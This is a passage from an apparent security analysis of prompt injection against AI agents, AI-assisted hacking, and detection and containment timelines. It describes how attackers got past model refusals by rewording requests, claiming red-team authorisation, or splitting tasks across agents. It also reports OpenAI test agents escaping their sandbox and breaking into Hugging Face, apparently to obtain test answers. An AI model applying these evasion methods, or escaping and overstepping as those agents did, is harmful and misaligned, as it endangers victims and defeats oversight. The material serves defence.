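Each fault saves the attacker a step. Without access control, an attacker on the same network can send the agent instructions directly instead of planting a message and waiting for the agent to read it. If the agent has a tool that runs code, the attacker doesn't need a separate software exploit, and if the network is open, the attacker can send the results out. An attacker who obtains a plain-text token can use it without going through the agent.

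The testers often got agents to comply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its computer. Many developers had tried to prevent such attacks with written instructions to the model, and some had added a second model to check its work, but neither was reliable. A checking model tends to approve commands that run tests or install packages because developers need them constantly, but an attacker can use the same commands to run malicious code.

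NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how long the attacks took, so its findings don't give a rate or a time-to-compromise. Its testers could also reach agents on an internal network, which a stranger sending email can't do.

### How controls lengthen the chain

A control can add a stage or make an existing stage less likely to succeed. The stranger above needed five days on average, with p at 20%. An outbound filter that let through one attempt in ten would cut p to 2% and raise the average to 50 days. If a person then caught three quarters of the attempts that passed the filter, p would fall to 0.5% and the average would rise to 200 days. Together, the two controls would stop 97.5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. This holds only if they fail independently, but a message that looks harmless to a filter may also look harmless to a person.

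**Isolation** means running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own files. An attacker who gets the agent to run code must then escape the sandbox before reaching anything else. However, the agent can't use the owner's files and programs unless the owner makes exceptions. OpenClaw ships with its sandbox switched off, which is one reason for its poor risk rating in Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks*.

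A sandbox gives little protection if the attacker can switch it off, as the holder of a stolen OpenClaw token could. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing sandbox limits outside the agent, for example in the operating system. Shan, Xin and colleagues (*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, 2026) tried 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw and found that it resisted sandbox escapes only 17% of the time on average. But their "sandbox" was a folder that the agent was supposed to stay inside, and the baseline tests logged attempts to leave it without blocking them. The 17% measures how often the agent stayed in the folder when nothing blocked it from leaving, which is poor evidence about a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

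With **narrow credentials**, an attacker again needs to escalate privileges, a step the agent had made unnecessary. If the mail assistant can read mail but not send it, the stranger needs another way to get the contract out, but the owner has to send her own mail. Restricting the assistant to this week's messages would protect older contracts, but then it couldn't find them for her. Some services don't offer that restriction. Mihić, in *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me*, an engineer's account of connecting the agent to Gmail, notes that Google's permissions to read, send or modify mail each apply to the whole mailbox. NVIDIA also recommends tokens that cover only the task at hand and expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use them.

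**Outbound filtering** restricts where the agent can send data. It slowed NVIDIA's testers and made their attacks less reliable, because they had to work entirely through the chat and restart sessions when the agent began refusing requests. They still extracted secrets through the chat. A stranger who plants a message for the agent to read can't see the owner's chat, so a filter probably hinders him more than it did the testers.

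A filter does not stop data sent to a destination on its permitted list. EchoLeak got its data out through a Microsoft service that was on Copilot's list. Brodt and colleagues mention an attack on a Salesforce agent in which a permitted domain had expired and anyone could buy it for $5. The filter also has to be on the path the data takes. In ShadowLeak, another zero-click attack that *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes, ChatGPT's research agent read a Gmail account and sent the data out from the provider's servers, so a filter on the user's network would not have blocked it. Strict filtering makes an agent much less useful for open-ended web research, and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

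Requiring a user's approval adds a step to an attack, because the user has to fail to notice it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that a flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, let another browser extension fake the user's click and have Claude read mail and documents. The company that found the flaw rated it high severity by default, but critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

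Shan and colleagues tested an approval layer with six language models. Without it, OpenClaw resisted the attack in 8 to 39 of the 47 scenarios (17% to 83%), depending on the model. With it, the range was 9 to 43 (19% to 92%). The gain may have been small because the layer sends a person only the actions that its checks flag as high-risk, so nobody reviews an attack that those checks miss.

If the mail assistant asked its owner to approve every action, and she spent 15 seconds checking each of 40 actions a day, she would spend ten minutes a day on approvals and might soon approve requests without reading them. Asking only before it sends mail to a new address would take much less of her time and still give her a chance to stop the stranger.

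Owners can also keep the agent from reading untrusted content. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Blocking outside mail stops strangers from using it to reach the agent, but the agent then can't summarise messages from customers and suppliers.

### Whether the attacker needs expertise

The prize competitions showed that finding an attack is much harder than reusing one, even though these attacks consist largely of ordinary language.

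EchoLeak took a specialist team months to find. Knowing the usual tricks was also not enough in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. They sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and even the most successful one worked only 4.3% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. An attack's wording and its fit to the scenario evidently mattered more than the choice of strategy.

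Attackers can sometimes discover weaknesses more easily by questioning an agent than by reverse engineering it. United Nations University describes how researchers at the security company Varonis kept asking Copilot follow-up questions until it revealed an undocumented web parameter, which they used to build a malicious link. Asking the questions took no special skill, but the researchers still had to recognise which answers mattered and combine three weaknesses into a working attack.

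An attack that still works takes almost no skill to reuse, because the attacker only has to send a finished message or link. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for all its customers at once, but people who run OpenClaw have to install the corrected version themselves. A novice with a copy of the old link could still compromise those who haven't.

For attacks that rely on persuading the model, reuse also depends on which model the agent runs. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop may be because the collection included attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro. Even so, an attacker who can only copy attacks would have had much less success after the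 upgrade.

Mihić's informal test fits this pattern. He sent himself emails with planted instructions and revised them each time OpenClaw's model caught one. A leading model caught every version, but cheaper models did not catch them reliably. The test is weak evidence on its own because he gives no counts and doesn't name the models, but it is consistent with the wide range that Shan and colleagues found across six models. Price and general ability are still poor guides to resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack.

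Mihić also points out that some agents switch to a cheaper model when the usual one is busy. The skill required to attack such an agent could temporarily fall without its owner changing anything. He advises owners to lock the agent to one model in its settings, which also ensures that security tests use the same model as the agent's daily work.

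## How AI assistance changes the attacker's time and skill

An attacker who can only copy finished attacks depends on someone more skilled to write new ones. AI tools can now do part of that work. They can explain an unfamiliar system, write exploit code and rewrite it when it fails, which mostly lowers the skill an attack requires. They can also run continuously against several targets at once, which mostly saves time.

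Forty hours of attack work takes a person a full working week. A program that runs day and night finishes it in under two days, and four copies would finish in ten hours if they could split the work evenly. Attacks rarely split that evenly, because most steps depend on the one before. An attacker can more easily use the extra copies against other targets, which shortens the time until the first target is compromised but not the time needed to compromise any particular one.

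An attacker can also gain more from AI assistance when the attack is hard without it. The stranger in the mail example needed twenty minutes and no expertise, so an AI tool could have saved him very little time. An expert needed ten days to find a wording that worked against the hardened version of the assistant. If a layman with an ordinary chatbot could find one within a day, the attack's Common Criteria score would fall from 12 to zero.

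### A novice with an expert's parameters

The 2005 model gives a rough idea of how much longer an attack takes when the attacker lacks skill. On the original version of CS60, the industrial control system that McQueen and colleagues studied, a novice needed 55.5 days to take over the most vulnerable component and an expert needed 2.9. If an AI tool gave the novice everything that distinguishes an expert in the model, the time needed would fall by 95%. This figure is calculated from an unvalidated model and assumes a perfect tool.

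The published formula gives the novice about 34 days instead of 55.5, and the fall is still more than 90%. It also allows the two skill parameters to be changed one at a time.

| Attacker | Estimated days |
|---|---|
| Novice | 34 |
| Novice with an expert's stock of ready exploits | 16 |
| Novice who can use every known vulnerability | 5.3 |
| Expert | 2.9 |

A tool that provides a larger collection of finished exploits roughly halves the novice's time-to-compromise, while one that can turn any known vulnerability into a working exploit cuts it by more than four fifths. Coding agents are more likely to help in the second way, because the novice's main limitation in the model is that he can't write or repair code.

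Help with the break-in saves a smaller share of the attacker's time when the goal requires more work afterward. In the model, a novice needs 146.5 days to control CS60's remote terminal units, including 90 days to work out how to command them. An AI tool that helped only with the break-in would cut the total to about 94 days. To match the expert's 5.9 days, the novice would need a tool that could also help with industrial control protocols.

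None of this changes the model's time for each task. If an agent could write a new exploit in six hours and run a ready one in one hour (both invented figures), the expert's 2.9 days would become three hours. AI could therefore greatly shorten an expert's attack without increasing their skill.

Officials made more modest claims when these tools were new. In FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024), Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division said that AI could bring a beginner to the intermediate level. The 2005 model happens to call its two middle skill levels "beginner" and "intermediate", and moving from the first to the second would cut the time on CS60 from 13.2 days to 6.5.

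### The logs of one low-skilled attacker

Some of the best evidence about unskilled attackers comes from a careless one who ran his AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory, and gave it to researchers at OALABS. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the directory held more than 1,000 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), along with evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

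In the attacks described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker often typed no more than "recon this". Claude then looked up exposed services, picked out likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, checked that they gave access and collected data. Claude and Codex were both supposed to refuse criminal work, but across all the sessions Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one. The attacker usually got past a block by rewording the request and stressing that he was part of an authorised red team, which is also what a real security tester would say.

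The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OALABS Research noted that both were at least a generation behind the newest models, which might explain some of their compliance and also means the attacker did all this without the most capable tools.

It is harder to say how much of his success came from the agents, because he ran nearly all his recorded attacks through Claude and there is no unaided baseline for comparison. The researchers judged his skill partly from his vague prompts, but an expert in a hurry might also type "recon this". His other mistakes are better evidence of inexperience. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name, and later confirmed his home IP address while investigating a break-in on one of his own machines. Still, someone who is bad at hiding their identity can be competent at breaking into servers.

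The logs don't show that the attacker made any money, although Claude wrote him reports that put dollar values on the stolen data, and he eventually got it to suggest extortion, selling access and direct theft. Failing to profit wouldn't lengthen TTC, which ends when the attacker gains control, because he had already gained control at the 14 companies. It could make later attacks less likely, since an attacker who can't sell what he steals has less reason to continue.

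### Prior skill still matters

Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, studied similar logs from a range of attackers and reached a less alarming conclusion about novices. It found that what attackers can achieve with AI depends largely on the skill they already have. Novices got tools that technically worked but did little, and they struggled to improve them.

| Operator | Skill, as Talos judged it | What happened with AI |
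|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding targets with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Got a working tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but had to keep persuading the model to fix it |
| Sender of bulk mail | Good with mail systems, weaker at software | Built a large platform, but its mail failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period |
| Thief of passwords and keys | Intermediate operator, weaker at software | Collected output from 54 targets; his list held 9,180 hosts |
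| Tester of Brazilian websites | Junior to intermediate | Had the model try about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked |

More capable groups gained much more from AI assistance. Talos describes Hephaestus, a private toolkit whose operators split each intrusion among more than a dozen agents with narrow tasks. No agent was given the whole objective, so no single request looked like an attack, and Talos found hardly any sign that the models objected. The toolkit could go from reconnaissance to lasting access without human involvement, and its operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

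The OALABS attacker may have had an easier goal, which would explain why his case seems to contradict Talos. Someone who will take any victim can try thousands of companies and keep those with an easy flaw. The password thief got output from about 0.6% of the hosts on his list, which was enough to fill his collection. For such an attacker, AI removes most of the need for skill. Someone who wants one particular company's contract can't switch targets when the easy methods fail, so expertise probably still matters then.

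For the same reason, the thief's 54 successes are weak evidence of how long any of the other 9,126 hosts would have withstood a determined attacker. They show that trying an attack now takes little effort. An owner can therefore expect more attempts, even if the TTC of her own system hasn't changed.

Refusals by the models also hinder novices more than experts. Among Talos's cases, a would-be bug hunter who gave a model unfocused orders was repeatedly asked for proof of authorisation, while the Hephaestus operators designed their requests to avoid this. But refusals are easy to get around. The OALABS attacker did so by rewording requests, and another attacker in the Talos study switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

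Evidence of this kind probably understates what skilled attackers do with AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the attackers Talos studied had exposed their records online by accident. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in such a collection. It is also weak evidence of how common any type of attacker is.

### Attacks that took hours

Since mid-2026, investigators have also published how long AI-assisted intrusions took. Some of these times come from intrusions that used ARTEX, an open-source program that connects language models to hacking tools. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised testing, but criminals and spies were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to an FBI alert of 13 November, some intrusions went from initial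 targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

A second case comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems and rotated the addresses they worked from. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes another intrusion, in which attackers used language models to automate credential theft and went from a developer's environment to full control of a company's cloud in less than 72 hours.

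The shortest times come from Codewall, a security startup that ran its own autonomous agent against two AI platforms: first Lilli, McKinsey's internal platform for its consulting business, and then Jack & Jill, a recruiting service whose voice agents talk to candidates and employers. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter* reports both claims.

| Case | Reported time | Starting point | End point |
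|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, some intrusions | Under 3 hours | Initial targeting | Privileged access |
| Mandiant's credential theft | Under 6 hours | Planning, with one victim's cloud already compromised | Thousands of other parties' credentials stolen |
| Google Cloud's developer case | Under 72 hours | The developer's environment | Full control of the cloud |
| Codewall against Lilli | About 2 hours | The agent's launch, presumably | Read and write access to a production database |
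| Codewall against Jack & Jill | Within 1 hour | The agent's launch, presumably | Administrator access to company accounts |

The ARTEX figure of six hours comes closest to TTC as McQueen and colleagues defined it, because it runs from the choice of a target to gaining privileges on it. It excludes the time the attacker took to break into the first victim's cloud, which might have been a day or a month. The attacker then worked from that cloud, whose legitimate addresses helped disguise the traffic.

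All five times also cover only attacks that succeeded. The FBI's three hours applies to "some intrusions", so it describes the fast end of the range. Like the 22-minute median on the Crucible training site, it leaves out failed attempts. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports, citing the security company CrowdStrike, that one espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Unless CrowdStrike missed most of the break-ins, well over half of the targets were not compromised, so the campaign has no median TTC.

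Victim counts should also distinguish attempted access from confirmed compromise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an ARTEX attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of them. According to iAfrica, the attackers tried to access that many, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162, or about 7%, as compromised.

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in Lilli and fixed it within a day, but said a forensic investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data. Jack & Jill also patched its flaws. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian thought the attack on Lilli was technically plausible, but that Codewall had overstated what it demonstrated and blurred the difference between being able to reach data and taking it. Nobody has independently verified the times, and Codewall sells AI security, so it benefits if they impress people.

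Both figures also leave out the work specialists did beforehand to build Codewall's agent. Leaving it out is fair when timing a reusable tool, but the figures don't show that a novice could have produced the same result. The attack on Jack & Jill mostly exploited ordinary web faults, such as a test login with a fixed one-time code and a missing check on users' roles. Codewall's agent also spent 28 rounds of conversation trying to get the voice agent Jack to ignore its safeguards, but they held, so the web login was the weaker way in.

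In the FBI's assessment, ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Its known users vary widely and include the espionage group and a South Korean gang of seven suspects, whom police arrested over attacks on more than 90 organisations. Experts may still be much faster with the tool than novices, so the three-hour figure and the FBI's claim about minimal expertise don't together imply that a novice needs three hours.

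### What $36 of compute bought

A controlled test can separate the effect of the AI software from the attacker's luck, choice of victim and earlier experience, which field reports can't do. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes a Princeton study of how much an attacker could improve an existing AI agent on a small budget. The study used InterCode-CTF, a set of security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text.

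The researchers allowed eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, and tried five ways of using it:

- running the same task repeatedly
- letting the agent take more steps
- rewriting the prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successes
- revising how the agent plans and uses its tools

The agent's success rate rose by more than 40% over the baseline. Rewriting the prompt looked the most dangerous of the five methods. Wei explains that security work suits this kind of improvement because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so a program can learn from each attempt without a person to grade it.

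If the whole gain came as a higher chance of success per attempt, say 14% instead of 10%, an attacker would need about seven attempts on average instead of ten, which is a useful but modest saving. The gain matters more for developers who test a model once and publish the result, because an attacker can improve the agent after the test.

The puzzles have no defender to block an account after a third failed login. Wei distinguishes between environments where earlier actions leave a trace and those where they don't, and repeated tries are an option only where they leave none. In real systems, they usually do leave a trace. The study also has no human novices. A trial to measure how far AI lowers the skill an attack requires would give two groups of novices the same targets and the same hours, but let only one group use AI. Neither the Princeton test nor the recovered logs include that comparison.

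The cost of $36 covers only a small experiment. Google's analysts call the price of the best models and of computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security. Some attackers avoid paying full price by using stolen access. The OALABS attacker's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, and access is now sold on a black market. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports prices between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Other attackers use cheap models, and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the ARTEX installations that the FBI's alert covers.

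### Time-to-exploit is a different clock

Incident responders often report time-to-exploit, which is the time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its first use in an attack. Unlike TTC, it describes a vulnerability rather than a particular system. If a software maker publishes a patch at noon on Monday and the first attack on the flaw comes at six that evening, the time-to-exploit is six hours. On Wednesday, an attacker with a ready exploit might need only ten minutes to compromise a company that still hasn't installed the patch, so that company's TTC is ten minutes. The same attacker might need weeks to compromise a company that installed the patch on Monday afternoon.

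The figure is negative if attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, which makes the attack a zero-day. According to Help Net Security, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is a weak basis for a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. Disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. If they grew at about the same rate, attackers were exploiting roughly the same share of known flaws in August as in January.

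More direct evidence shows that AI shortens the time between a patch and an attack. In September, Google's analysts had not seen criminals run a fully autonomous attack. By November they had found an exposed server with a system of agents called exploit_agent, which compared popular web programs before and after a patch, located the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that the delay between patch and attack was a matter of hours. A comment in the system's settings described it as a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear how much of it the automated exploits had obtained.

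Attackers have always been able to use a patch to work out where to look for a flaw. AI shortens the time between a patch and an exploit, and also makes that time harder to measure. After PHP, a widely used web programming language, received two patches on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Timing the first published code would have given a very short gap, but wouldn't have shown when a working attack existed. The false exploits may have slowed attackers down, as McQueen and colleagues once suggested, but they also wasted the time of defenders, who had to check each one.

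The same distinction applies to agent software. Researchers demonstrated the malicious-link attack on OpenClaw two days after the corrected version came out. No criminal had used the attack in that case, so the two days aren't a time-to-exploit. But the difference between two days and six hours hardly matters for an owner who updates once a month.

### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and they can start before the software is released. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that Google has one agent, Big Sleep, that looks for vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, that repairs them. In a test summarised by the newsletter tl;dr sec, the design-software company Figma ran Claude Code and Codex on 66 real vulnerabilities that its earlier checks had missed. Together the agents caught 50 of them (75.8%). Figma also raised the share of the agents' warnings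 that were correct from 15% to 80%.

When defenders use AI agents to find and fix vulnerabilities, how much longer an attack takes depends on the attacker. If the engineers of CS60 had removed three quarters of the 19 vulnerabilities on its weakest component, five would have remained, and an expert's estimated time under the 2005 formula would have risen only from 2.9 to 4.8 days. A novice who relies on the same agents as the defender is worse off, because the remaining flaws are mostly ones those agents failed to find. He would need a better model than the defender's or some skill of his own.

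That protection lasts only as long as defenders keep up. A new model may find some of the 16 flaws that older models missed, and the advantage then goes to whichever side runs it first. Defenders also have to install the fix on every system they own, while an attacker can start as soon as one exploit works.

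## Why misuse of an agent is hard to detect in time

An attack that gets past every preventive control can still fail if somebody notices it and stops it before it finishes. Whether a time-to-compromise is long enough therefore depends on how quickly the defender notices and responds. For example, a building that takes an hour to break into is well protected if a guard checks it every ten minutes, but barely protected if the guard checks it once a week.

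### Protection, detection and response

The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this as a condition in his book *Time Based Security* (1999):

P > D + R

P, the protection time, is how long the defences delay an attacker once the attack has begun. D is the time until the defender learns of the attack, and R is the time the defender then takes to stop it. If a burglar needs 30 minutes to open a safe, the alarm rings after one minute and the police take ten more to arrive, the safe is secure in Schwartau's sense.

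Suppose a planted message makes the mail assistant find the supplier contract and send it to a stranger, all within 40 seconds. A monitoring tool raises its first alert after five minutes, and an analyst needs another ten to read the alert and switch the assistant off. D + R is therefore 15 minutes, and the contract was sent more than 14 minutes before the assistant was switched off.

A faster analyst wouldn't help, because the alert itself comes four minutes and 20 seconds too late. To save the contract, the defender has to prevent the theft or delay it. Taking away the assistant's permission to write to strangers would prevent it. If the mail server instead holds every message to a new address for 20 minutes, P rises to 20 minutes and 40 seconds, which leaves the analyst more than five minutes to spare. However, legitimate messages to new contacts also arrive 20 minutes late, and the delay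 doesn't help on a night when no analyst is on duty.

Late alerts are still useful when an attack continues. If the assistant were sending a thousand contracts, one every 40 seconds, an analyst who stopped it after 15 minutes would keep all but the first 22 from being sent.

The defender can also gain time by looking for the attack at an earlier step. In the original mail example, a filter that checked mail on arrival would have had the whole weekend to catch the stranger's message, while a tool that monitored only the assistant's actions would have had less than a minute.

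Breakout time is the usual measure of how long a defender has to respond to a conventional intrusion. It runs from the intruder's first foothold to their move onto a second system. The security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Breakout time isn't a time-to-compromise, because it leaves out the time taken to gain the foothold. The intruder may also have hours of work left after reaching the second system.

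The average breakout time is a better guide for planning, although individual times vary a lot. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution, a defender who needed 15 minutes to detect and respond, half the average, would be too late in about 40% of cases. The theft through the mail assistant has no breakout time, because the attacker gets the contract without moving to a second system.

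### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

Security tools often look for a login from an unfamiliar place, a program that doesn't belong on a computer, or traffic to a suspicious address. A hijacked mail assistant may show none of these signs. It logs in with its usual token, acts in its owner's name, uses the search and mail tools she approved, and sends the contract through the company's own mail server.

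The mail server's log would show that her account searched for a contract at 9:01 and sent a message with one attachment a few seconds later. The same two lines would appear if she had asked the assistant to send the contract to the supplier's new lawyer. This log doesn't include the text that prompted the actions, which is where the two cases differ. Even a fuller log would help little if nobody read it, which is why OWASP's intrusion-detection factor gives 8 out of 9 to an application with unreviewed logs.

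An unfamiliar action by an AI agent is only weak evidence that someone has hijacked it, since its owner's requests vary and the model may choose different tools for the same request on different days. Ordinary business software is easier to monitor because it repeats the same tasks. A payroll program that suddenly opened sales contracts would stand out.

Attacks that use one tool to set up the use of another are also hard to detect because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, each step looks benign in isolation. Opening a contract is normal, and so is sending an attachment. A monitoring tool has to connect the two actions and determine that the recipient has no legitimate reason to receive the contract.

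### What each kind of record can show

Companies have several kinds of record to look at, and each would give a different picture of the mail theft.

| Record | What it contains | What it would show in the mail case | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity logs | Which account used which system, when and from where | The assistant using its normal token | Whose instructions it was following |
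| Endpoint tools | Programs, files and connections on a computer | Probably nothing unusual | Anything the assistant does on its vendor's servers |
| Behavioural baselines | Departures from an account's usual activity | One more message to a new address | A single theft that resembles ordinary work |
| Agent traces | Requests, text the agent read, tool calls and sometimes its written reasoning | The stranger's paragraph, then the search and the message | Activity outside the agent |

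Identity logs are most useful when an attacker steals an agent's token and uses it elsewhere, because the account then appears in an unexpected place. They can also reveal an unusual pace of work. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends monitoring for machine identities that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human". Such behavior would be unusual for a payroll account but is normal for an agent working as intended.

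Endpoint tools work best when the attack involves running code. After an AI-driven break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the detection software vendor Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to rules its customers could switch on, and claimed that its rules already cover such behaviour. This is plausible, since the intruder ran code on Hugging Face's servers. But a matching rule only means that an alert was possible. Someone still has to pick that alert out from the others, and the mail theft, which starts no new program, might not match any rule.

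A behavioural baseline can reveal misuse only if the misuse causes a change that is large compared with normal variation. Suppose the number of new addresses the assistant writes to each day follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of three. It would write to four or more on 35% of ordinary days, so one extra message would be weak evidence of misuse, while a hundred would be unmistakable.

Of these four records, only the agent trace would contain the stranger's paragraph. To use it, the company has to store the trace and link each tool call to the text the model had just read. Storing the trace creates a second copy of private mail, which somebody could steal. If the assistant runs on a vendor's servers, the company may receive only part of the trace. The model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of why it acted.

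### A thousand false alarms a day

A detector that is right almost all the time can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones.

| | Actions per day | Alarms per day |
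|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

About 1,010 alarms go off each day, and fewer than ten of them, or roughly 1%, are real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, the company needs more than ten analysts to cover 84 hours of work a day. Analysts who find nothing in 99 alarms out of 100 will also start closing them faster.

The 99% catch rate is generous, since the detectors in the public email contest missed far more than 1% of the successful messages. But raising it would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten malicious actions would still produce 1,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

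One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same action. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the pair would catch 9.8 of the ten malicious actions on average and produce about one false alarm a day. In practice the errors overlap, since an unusual but legitimate request may trigger both detectors, so the gain would be smaller.

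Defenders can also watch something that nobody has a reason to touch. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting fake identities, credentials and systems, partly because AI agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Suppose a fake password catches only two of the ten malicious actions but causes one false alarm a day. Two thirds of its alarms would then be real. Fake documents would work less well around a mail assistant, because an assistant that has not been hijacked might open one while searching for "supplier contract", for the same reason that a hijacked one would.

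### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has published an unusually detailed account of detecting an attack by AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped their closed test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The case shows how an AI-driven intrusion looked to a defender who did not at first know who was behind it. It doesn't provide a time-to-compromise for an agent, because no attacker had hijacked the agents.

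AI also raised the first signal. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through security data, and correlating several signals flagged the compromise. But the warning apparently didn't reach a person quickly enough. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security layers produced signals, but that the alerts did not get the priority they should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes a failure to alert the on-call team. The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

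| Time (UTC, July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, outside Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July, 19:53 | The agents have full control of one Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 22:43 | They have administrator access to several clusters of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
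| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |

"Why human-speed defense has failed", an SC Media commentary by David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, argues that defence must now run at the speed of the attack. The times in the Hugging Face attack are weak evidence for that, because nearly three hours passed between control of one server and administrator access to the clusters. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the time from the first code the agents ran at Hugging Face to that access at just under 13 hours. A person who received a clear warning early that Saturday evening could have cut the agents off before they reached the clusters. If administrator access is the end point, P was measured in hours, and Hugging Face failed to stop the attack in time because D was even longer. In the 40-second mail theft, by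 contrast, no human could have responded in time.

OpenAI had better access to records of its agents' actions, but took longer to understand them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, 12 days before the first action in the table. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If D ended at the first alert, OpenAI would have a negative detection time for an intrusion it failed to stop. D should therefore run until somebody understands an alert well enough to act on it.

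### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The agents acted every 22 seconds on average for four and a half days. On 11 July they took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. At one minute per action, a person would need 294 hours, or about 37 working days, to review them all.

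Hugging Face used AI analysis agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't give an exact figure, and nobody did the same work by hand for comparison.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models running on their providers' servers, but the providers' safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model beforehand. Having to find one during an incident adds directly to R.

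The agents' output also made the investigation harder. SANS describes responders sorting through events mixed with the agents' monologues and test code that resembled rootkits (malicious programs that hide an intruder's presence). According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered.

Most victims would have less evidence than Hugging Face did. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reconstructed the actions by matching its own records with the intruder's logs, which it retrieved from an outside server the agents had used as a base. The total of 17,613 actions therefore doesn't measure how much Hugging Face's monitoring picked up during the attack.

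### Measuring containment

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's time-to-contain combines detection and response in one number. The start of an incident is as hard to define as the end point of a compromise. The July intrusion took up to 108 hours to contain if counted from the first recorded action, but at most about 52 hours if counted from the first code the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers, which the published times place on 11 July. The second figure is fairer to Hugging Face, which could hardly have detected events on other companies' machines.

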